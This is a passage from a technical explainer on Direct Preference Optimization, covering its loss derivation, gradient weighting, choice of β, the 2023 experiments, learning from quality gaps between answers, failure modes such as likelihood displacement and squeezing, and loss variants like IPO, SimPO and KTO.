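The first term is the implicit reward, written $\hat r(x, y)$. It is positive for answers the policy is more likely to produce than the reference model is, and negative for answers it is less likely to produce. The second term contains the sum over all possible answers, which is infeasible to compute, but the term is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

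In the example with answers A, B and C, Z was 2.6 at β = 1, and its logarithm is 0.956:

| Answer | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Implicit reward | Implicit reward + log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.462 | 0.836 | 1.79 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.346 | 0.143 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.192 | −0.956 | 0 |

The last column contains the original Bradley-Terry scores.

Now insert this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The term β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

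$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The implicit rewards of A and B differ by 0.836 − 0.143 = 0.693, and σ(0.693) is two thirds, the share of comparisons that A won against B.

The last step is to put the policy being trained, π, in place of π\* and choose its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. As with a reward model, this means minimising the negative logarithm of the probability:

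$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of a network's score. It needs only the log-probabilities of stored answers, which a language model can compute exactly. Training requires no separate reward model and no sampling.

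Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss on each pair is log 2 = 0.693. On the 38 comparisons of A, B and C, the optimal policy lowers the average loss to 0.530, the same minimum the Bradley-Terry scores reached. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO also works for full rankings, because Z(x) cancels from the Plackett-Luce formula in the same way.

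### Which rewards a policy can represent

Does writing the reward in terms of a policy rule out some rewards? Rafailov and colleagues prove that it doesn't rule out any that matter. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, so nothing is lost by keeping one from each class. The theorem states that if β > 0 and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, every class contains exactly one reward of the form

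$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

One exists because subtracting β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt, from any reward in the class gives the implicit reward of that reward's optimal policy. There is only one. If two policies π and π′ gave rewards differing by f(x), then π′ would equal π times $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ for every answer. The probabilities of both policies sum to 1, so f(x) must be 0. Both sets of scores, 1.79, 1.10 and 0 and 101.79, 101.10 and 100, therefore lead to the implicit rewards in the table.

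The reference model must give every answer a nonzero probability, because an answer with zero reference probability has no finite log-ratio and the optimal policy could never produce it. Ordinary language models meet this condition because they give every token some probability, but many answers are so unlikely that no practical amount of training would make them common.

The theorem covers all probability distributions, including those a given network cannot represent. It does not guarantee that a dataset determines a single policy. If raters had compared only A with B, any policy that made A 4/3 times as probable as B would minimise the loss, whatever probability it gave to C. Some of these policies assign lower probabilities to both A and B than the reference model does, so likelihood displacement can arise in this way.

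### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$\nabla L = -\beta\; \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Descending this gradient pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one. The factor σ(…) is the weight of the pair. It equals 1 minus the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the recorded preference, so it is largest for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly:

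| Implicit reward of preferred answer minus rejected | Predicted probability of the recorded preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 (before training) | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.693 (A over B at the optimum) | 0.67 | 0.405 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Training stops when the opposing pushes cancel, as it does when fitting Bradley-Terry scores. At the optimum, each of A's 8 wins over B has a weight of 1/3 and each of B's 4 wins over A has a weight of 2/3, so the weights on each side add up to 2.67.

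Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without DPO's weight on each pair. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times. Without the weight, training keeps pushing down the probability of a rejected answer just as strongly, and it can lower the loss indefinitely by doing so. However, the weight can give labelling errors a large influence on training, because it is larger for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, and a mislabelled pair looks like one of these.

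### Running the training

As in RLHF, the reference model is normally a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. If the pairs come from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the starting model on the preferred answers. This makes the answers in the pairs more typical of the reference model, as the derivation assumes.

The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities for all the answers once, store them and remove the model from memory. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 6* of his course that this cuts peak memory use by about half. PPO needs up to four models during training, while the DPO runs described in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) use this method and load only the policy.

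For each batch, the program runs the policy over both answers of every pair and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens, leaving out the prompt. The loss then takes three lines of Python:

```python
policy_gap = policy_logp_w - policy_logp_l
ref_gap = ref_logp_w - ref_logp_l
loss = -logsigmoid(beta * (policy_gap - ref_gap)).mean()
```

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −35, and after some training the policy gives them −38 and −36. The policy gap is −2 and the reference gap is −5, a difference of 3. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards differ by 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. The policy is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected answer as the preferred one, but the pair counts as correctly ranked because the implicit reward measures the change from the reference model.

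DPO uses low learning rates. Rafailov and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ with batches of 64 pairs, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives a peak of $9 \times 10^{-7}$ with batches of 256. For comparison, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) used $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for the supervised fine-tuning before its DPO runs.

Settings kept from earlier stages can reduce accuracy at such low rates. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks and uses a balancing mechanism to spread the work among them. DPO at first made this model less accurate than its supervised starting point, although the same recipe did not reduce accuracy in an ordinary network. After the developers switched off the balancing mechanism, DPO improved the answers without harming reasoning.

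### Choosing β

β determines how far the policy must move to express the preference probabilities that best fit the data, though in theory it does not affect the probabilities themselves. A's two-to-one lead over B requires an implicit reward difference of 0.693, so the odds of writing A rather than B must rise by a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$ relative to the reference model. That factor is 2 at β = 1, 4 at β = 0.5 and 1,024 at β = 0.1. Lambert notes that in DPO the data and β fix the final distance from the reference model, whereas reinforcement learning can adjust its penalty during the run.

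Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and LLM-jp-4 was also trained with 0.5. A suitable β depends on the exact form of the loss. One of the runs in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* used β = 5, but it divided each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length. For answers of 500 tokens, this is equivalent to β = 0.01 in the ordinary loss.

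The theory describes the policy that perfect training would eventually reach, but real runs stop earlier. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β also multiplies the gradient, so lowering β slows training. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain gradient descent at one fixed learning rate. The KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 to 0.83 at β = 0.002, as expected from the usual account that a lower β allows more divergence. At much smaller values of β, however, the policy hardly moved.

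Kruzhilov explains this with a simple model. Suppose that training effectively stops on a pair once the gradient with respect to its log-ratio gap, Δ, falls below a tolerance τ. The gap is then

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right) \quad \text{for } \beta > 2\tau.$$

When β is below 2τ, the gradient is too small from the start. The gap is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and shrinks at higher values. In his experiments τ was about 0.0006, so the peak was near 0.003, far below the usual β of 0.1. The AdamW optimiser rescales gradients, which also hides much of the effect until β is very small. For most developers, this is a reason to tune β and the learning rate together, since a policy that has barely changed may need a higher learning rate rather than a lower β.

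#### What to record during training

The loss alone is a poor measure of progress, because it depends only on the product of β and Δ. A run with β = 0.1 and Δ = 10 has the same loss, 0.313, as one with β = 0.01 and Δ = 100, although the second policy has moved much further. Kruzhilov found runs that had nearly identical loss curves but differed several-fold in KL divergence.

It is therefore worth recording the average log-ratio gap on held-out pairs and the KL divergence on fresh samples from the policy, as well as the share of held-out pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers should be plotted separately, because the gap between them can widen while the preferred answers become less probable, as happened in a run that Lambert shows.

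None of these numbers measures the quality of new answers, so developers also need to test checkpoints on real tasks. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open language model Olmo 3 with only one pass over the preference pairs and tuned the amount of data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that stopping early was important for good results.

### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models with up to 6 billion parameters.

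In the first task, the model had to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the team could measure exactly how much reward each method gained. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to form six preference pairs per opening. They then did 22 training runs with DPO, PPO and simpler methods, varying β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target KL divergence from 3 to 12 for PPO.

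DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even outperformed PPO trained on the classifier's true scores, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain PPO's lower reward. The two methods share an objective, and PPO optimised it less well in these runs.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Both DPO and PPO started from the same 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model, fine-tuned on human summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's results fell much more than DPO's. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO's summaries won 36% of comparisons with the human-written ones and PPO's won 26%.

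To check GPT-4's verdicts, the team asked 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students with a technical background, to compare summaries. The volunteers preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of 272 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so this is evidence of a modest lead. GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but favoured PPO with a simpler prompt, choosing DPO only 47% of the time. The team used the first prompt for its main results because GPT-4's verdicts with it matched the volunteers' choices better.

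The third task, single-turn dialogue, provides the weakest comparison with PPO. The team trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. For PPO, they took a publicly available model trained on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia model. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did as well or better. Apart from this compute-heavy sampling, DPO was the only method to improve on the preferred answers in the dataset. But the test never included a working PPO policy, so it provides little evidence about which method is better for dialogue. GPT-4 again made mistakes as the judge, and in one published example it accepted 11 as the answer to 7 plus 2.

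These results showed that a much simpler procedure could compete with the PPO implementations of 2023, but not how DPO compares with carefully tuned reinforcement learning on larger models.

### Where the pairs come from

The original recipe is to sample two answers from the reference model and have people choose between them, but developers often reuse public datasets whose answers come from other models. Lambert reports that including some answers from the model being trained helps, because the loss then acts on text the model would write. He also says labels from AI models work as well as human ones for DPO, and that most recent projects use a strong language model as the judge.

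Like any method based on Bradley-Terry, DPO has difficulty with disagreement among raters. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that it tends to favour the majority's preferences. One remedy they list is MinMax-DPO, which trains the policy to do as well as possible for the group of raters it serves worst.

### Learning from the gap between two answers

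Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality, or delta, between a preferred and a rejected answer, even if both are worse than what the model can already write.

They demonstrated the idea with a deliberately trivial measure of quality, the number of bold headings in an answer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 5.9 headings on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO training on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word was a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1. When both answers in each pair had three headings, the average was almost unchanged at 6.1.

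The same contrast between imitation and DPO appears in tests of general ability. These are average benchmark scores, which are not comparable between the Llama and Olmo rows because the benchmarks differ:

| Model | Preferred and rejected answers | Before | After imitating the preferred answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both from weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own, over those of a 3B model | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
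| Olmo 3 7B, development version | Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

The formula for the optimal policy helps to explain how a model can surpass both of its teachers. Recall Pukdee and colleagues' result that if a strong model writes every preferred answer and a weak model every rejected one, an answer's Bradley-Terry score is the log of the ratio of their probabilities. Substituting this score into the optimum gives

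$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{strong}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{weak}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. The reference model is right 70% of the time, the stronger teacher 60% and the weaker teacher 50%. The ratio of the stronger teacher's probability to the weaker's is 1.2 for the right answer and 0.8 for the wrong one. At β = 1, the optimal policy is right (0.7 × 1.2)/(0.7 × 1.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 78% of the time, whereas imitating the stronger teacher would lower the model's accuracy towards 60%. But the ratio rewards every difference between the teachers, not just correctness, so if the stronger teacher also uses more headings, the policy will learn to use more of them too.

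Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression. With enough dimensions, learning from the difference between two teachers probably improves even a student that is better than both, provided training stops in time. This works because the teachers' mistakes are unlikely to line up with the student's.

#### How large the gap should be

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its original preference data came from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and labelling the answers with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. The team replaced these data with pairs of answers from two smaller Qwen models, always marking the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as preferred and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's as rejected. Training on these pairs raised the average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the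 original data. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of pairs, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average score of 62.9.

They then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average quality gap between preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The gap was not the only thing that mattered. Preferred answers from a model much weaker than Tülu produced smaller gains than their gap would predict. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made Tülu worse, possibly because DPO was training it away from answers better than its own. A sensible rule is to use preferred answers at least roughly as good as the model's own and rejected answers that are clearly worse.

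*Olmo 3* reached a similar conclusion. For the general chat version of the model, a first attempt to improve an older dataset with a stronger judge and newer answer generators made the results worse. The suspected cause was that nearly all the answers were now good, so the pairs contained little contrast. Performance recovered once every prompt had some answers from weak models and the worst answer was always used as the rejected one. For the reasoning version, DPO improved mathematics and coding but lowered the score on a test of precise instruction following from 79.7 to 75.2. A later stage of reinforcement learning made up for such losses and worked better after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning, averaging 74.1 against 71.9 in a single run of each.

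What models learn from the gap is less clear when the task is reasoning. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. Widening the gap between the models that wrote the solutions barely changed the results in mathematics but steadily improved them in science and coding. Training on only the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality, as rated by a language model, matched or beat training on all 16,500.

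Whether the final answers were right mattered surprisingly little. The researchers paired solutions written by the same model in all four combinations of right and wrong. All four raised the average mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the wrong answer was preferred to the right one. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning steps. But a right solution should usually be better reasoned than a wrong one, and preferring the wrong one still helped, so some of the gain may also come from DPO training on this kind of text in general. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, however, reversing the preferences made the model worse, so which solution is preferred matters in at least some settings.

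## How DPO fails, and when to use reinforcement learning instead

The DPO loss measures how far the policy has raised one answer relative to another, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. The reference model from the earlier examples writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. If we train it only on pairs in which A beats B, A could fall to 0.15 and B to 0.05, while C rises to 0.80. At β = 1, the implicit reward is then log(0.15/0.20) = −0.29 for A and log(0.05/0.30) = −1.79 for B. The gap of 1.50 lowers the loss on the pair from 0.693 to 0.201. But the policy now writes C, the worst answer, more often than before, and the average Bradley-Terry score of its answers has dropped from 0.69 to 0.32.

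If the data had included pairs with C, the loss would have penalised this policy. But the data for a real prompt usually cover only two of an enormous number of possible answers, and the loss hardly constrains which other answers gain the probability that those two lose.

### Likelihood displacement

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the preferred answers can fall even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

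Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, the number of training examples or the length of the answers. Razin and colleagues tested a case too simple for most of these explanations. They gave models a statement and trained them to say whether they agreed with it, using DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The table shows how far the preferred token fell at its worst point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts:

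| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability before | Lowest probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
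| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

The displacement was catastrophic when the two answers meant nearly the same thing. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it say "Yes".

A network's answers share parameters, so a small gradient step on one pair doesn't always make the preferred answer more likely, as it would if the policy had a separate adjustable number for every answer. The network's last layer holds a list of weights for each token. Multiplying that list by the hidden state gives the token's logit, a number whose exponential is proportional to the token's probability. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's weights minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of every token whose weights point in that direction.

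Suppose the lists are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (0, −1), because their shared first entry cancels. Adding this difference to the hidden state leaves the logit of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the probabilities start at 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, they change to 0.31, 0.02 and 0.67.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a warning score that developers can compute before training. Write $H_w$ and $H_l$ for the sums of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

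$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. To test the score, the team trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the CHES ranking of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Training on higher-scoring sets lowered the probability of the preferred answers more, while training on the lowest-scoring sets raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the drop, so it can occur even when the two answers differ in wording.

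In the most worrying experiment, the team tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, although both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every unsafe prompt, and a judge preferred refusals. Since the models usually refused, over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

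Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a term that imitates the preferred answer also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The models had written all these answers themselves, so sampling from the current policy does not rule out displacement. But DPO has made many models better at following general instructions, which suggests that displacement there is often benign.

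### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask where the lost probability goes. Their answer begins with what happens when training pushes one answer down. Give each answer i a logit $u_i$ and take a gradient step of size η that lowers the log-probability of the rejected answer l:

$$u_l \leftarrow u_l - \eta\,(1 - \pi_l), \qquad u_i \leftarrow u_i + \eta\,\pi_i \quad (i \neq l)$$

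Each of the other logits rises in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the most likely answer gains most. Here is one step with η = 1:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.60 | 0.683 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.253 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.062 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The rejected answer had almost no probability to lose, so nearly all of the 0.08 that the most likely answer gained came from answers that nobody had rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is worst when the rejected answer was already improbable, as it often is when another model wrote the answers in the pairs.

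An equally strong upward push on the preferred answer would cancel the effect if it acted on the same logits. In a language model it often doesn't, because once the two answers diverge, their later tokens follow different text, so the upward and downward pushes act on different next-token distributions.

Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in real models by training Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and other responses. All of these fell during DPO. They also tracked the sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than the preferred answer's had risen during supervised fine-tuning. A policy that puts this much probability on its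 most likely tokens easily starts repeating phrases.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer improbable, so lowering their probability does less unintended damage. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with the ordinarily fine-tuned one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude, although Claude's figure fell to 54% after six epochs.

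*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same pattern in small coding models. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as one phenomenon and proposes a different optimiser to counter it. Even so, Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest checking for pairs of answers that the model represents too similarly, while Ren and Sutherland's suggest checking for rejected answers that the model would hardly ever write.

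### Preferences that look certain

A different problem arises when every rater prefers A to B. Bradley-Terry then requires an infinite score gap between them, so the optimal policy never produces B, however large the weight β on the KL penalty.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that preferences often look unanimous in small samples. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose A 51% of the time. With one comparison per pair, which is typical, every preference looks unanimous.

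RLHF uses the same Bradley-Terry loss but overfits less, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this is because it trains a separate reward model. Developers regularise that model and stop its training early, so it underfits the preference data and its score gaps stay finite. The KL penalty can then counterbalance the reward. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their own method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), comes from a more general objective:

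$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here μ is the distribution that the comparison answers come from, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO. The log-odds have no upper limit, and they make a rise in winning probability from 0.990 to 0.993 worth as much as one from 0.50 to 0.60. IPO uses the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Write Δ for the log-ratio gap, that is, the implicit reward gap divided by β. The IPO loss on a pair is

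$$\left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

This is a squared error with a fixed target, so overshooting costs as much as falling short. The next table gives the best gap at β = 0.1 when raters have compared two answers only with each other:

| Share of raters who prefer the winner | Best Δ under DPO | Best Δ under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 22 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5.0 |

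IPO limits how far the two answers move apart, but they can still fall together. Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

### When the reference model ranks the answers wrongly

A policy can satisfy either loss and still give the rejected answer a higher probability, as in the earlier example with reference log-probabilities of −40 for the preferred answer and −35 for the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the IPO margin must be large enough to overcome this kind of deficit. At β = 0.1 the margin is 5, which equals the deficit in the example, so the two answers become equally likely.

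Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, build a larger claim on this. They argue that the derivation of DPO silently assumes that the optimal RLHF policy gives every preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. For a given pair, this holds only if

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)}{\beta}.$$

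The condition fails if the reference model is too strongly biased towards the rejected answer, or if β is too large. Yang and colleagues' counterexample is a region of policies that favour the preferred answer more than the reference model does, but still rank it below the rejected one. These policies have a lower DPO loss than the reference model. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives.

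The condition fails for the three answers, but they don't support that conclusion. Raters preferred A to C in 12 of 14 comparisons, which gives a score gap of 1.79, but the reference model is 2.5 times as likely to write C as A. At β = 4, the optimal RLHF policy still writes C more often than A (A 26% of the time, B 33% and C 41%). This policy also gives the lowest possible DPO loss on the 38 comparisons, 0.530, so the two methods agree on a policy that most raters would dislike. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the RLHF optimum gives the rejected answer a higher probability in such cases, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof of a shared optimum requires Bradley-Terry but no condition on the reference model. The result is better read as a warning that, under both methods, a policy trained with a strong KL penalty keeps the reference model's mistakes.

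Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck in this region, because the gradient shrinks as the policy improves. How much it shrinks depends on β. In the example with log-probabilities of −40 and −35, the weight on the pair starts at 0.5. At β = 0.1, it falls only to 0.38 by the time the two answers are equally likely, so DPO is unlikely to get stuck. At β = 1, it falls to 0.007 by the same point.

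Their fix, constrained preference optimisation, adds constraints to the RLHF objective that push the preferred answer's probability above the rejected one's. A variant works without a reward model, and they report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. One difficulty is that a 500-token answer normally has a much lower probability than a 50-token one, however good it is. Making the longer answer more probable than the shorter one could require a very large change to the model for no gain in quality.

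DPO and reinforcement learning are also only guaranteed to share an optimum if the network can represent it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines a policy over three answers with only one adjustable parameter. When raters had compared each pair ten times, DPO gave the second answer the highest probability, 0.48. When 50 of the 60 comparisons were between the first and third answers, it gave the second the lowest, 0.21, and the average true reward fell from 1.17 to 0.895. IPO also got the order wrong in the unbalanced case, but the paper's modified method, AuxDPO, got it right. Large networks are far more flexible, but they can't represent every distribution over answers either, so how often each kind of pair appears in the data can affect what DPO learns.

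### The variants and the defects they address

Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss, most of them aimed at a single defect. In the table below, $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are the log-ratios of policy to reference for the two answers, and $\Delta = \rho_w - \rho_l$. The policy's log-probabilities for the answers are $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$, and the answers' lengths in tokens are $n_w$ and $n_l$. The ordinary DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$.

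| Defect | Variant | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences look certain | IPO | $(\Delta - 1/(2\beta))^2$ |
| A share q of labels is wrong | Conservative DPO | $-(1-q)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - q\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ |
| Strong and weak preferences count equally | Offset DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta - m)$ |
| Long answers dominate the sums | Length-normalised DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\rho_w/n_w - \beta\rho_l/n_l)$ |
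| Length effects, and the cost of a reference model | SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\ell_w/n_w - \beta\ell_l/n_l - \gamma)$ |
| Separate fine-tuning stage and reference model | ORPO | $-\ell_w - \lambda\log\sigma(\log\text{odds}_w - \log\text{odds}_l)$ |
| Ratings of single answers, no pairs | KTO | $w(y)\,(1 - h(x, y))$ |
| Preferred answer becomes less likely | DPO with an imitation term | $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \lambda\ell_w$ |

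Conservative DPO gives a finite target, as IPO does. If q is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy's implicit rewards predict the recorded preference with probability 0.9. The offset m in offset DPO grows with the strength of the preference, like the margin that Meta used in Llama 2's reward model.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) replaces DPO's log-ratio with the average log-probability per token, and its loss is low only when the preferred answer's score exceeds the rejected one's by at least γ. Suppose the preferred answer has 100 tokens and a total log-probability of −80, while the rejected one has 40 tokens and a total of −36. The rejected answer is more probable as a whole, but the preferred one has the higher average, −0.8 against −0.9. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. The odds of an answer are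 its probability divided by one minus that probability.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) suits products that collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer at a time. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) traces it to prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO that point is a baseline b, equal to β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence. For a good answer, h is σ(r̂ − b), so the loss falls as the implicit reward r̂ rises above the baseline. For a bad answer, h is σ(b − r̂). The weight w(y) can balance the two kinds of rating when one is rarer.

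Newer variants go after displacement more directly. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, split the loss into separate terms for the two answers:

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-\rho_w}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\big(1 + e^{\rho_w}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\big(1 + e^{\rho_l}\big)$$

The terms containing $\rho_w$ are smallest when the preferred answer is twice as probable as it is under the reference model. Lowering the rejected answer's probability can no longer make up for a fall in the preferred answer's probability.

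In *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, Lan (2026) considers pairs in which both answers are good, such as two with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO treats the second simply as the rejected answer. Lan's method uses the rewards to change the weight on the rejected answer, and it can be added to other DPO variants.

Lambert tells his students that the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning matters far less than the base model and the data. Geng and colleagues' experiments support him on data, since DPO helped or harmed depending on which models wrote the pairs, with everything else unchanged. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives a reason: the gradient contains more signal and less noise when labels are consistent and the preferred answer is much better. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison and colleagues compared the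 components of preference training. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points, more than any other change, including the switch from DPO to PPO.

### DPO against online reinforcement learning

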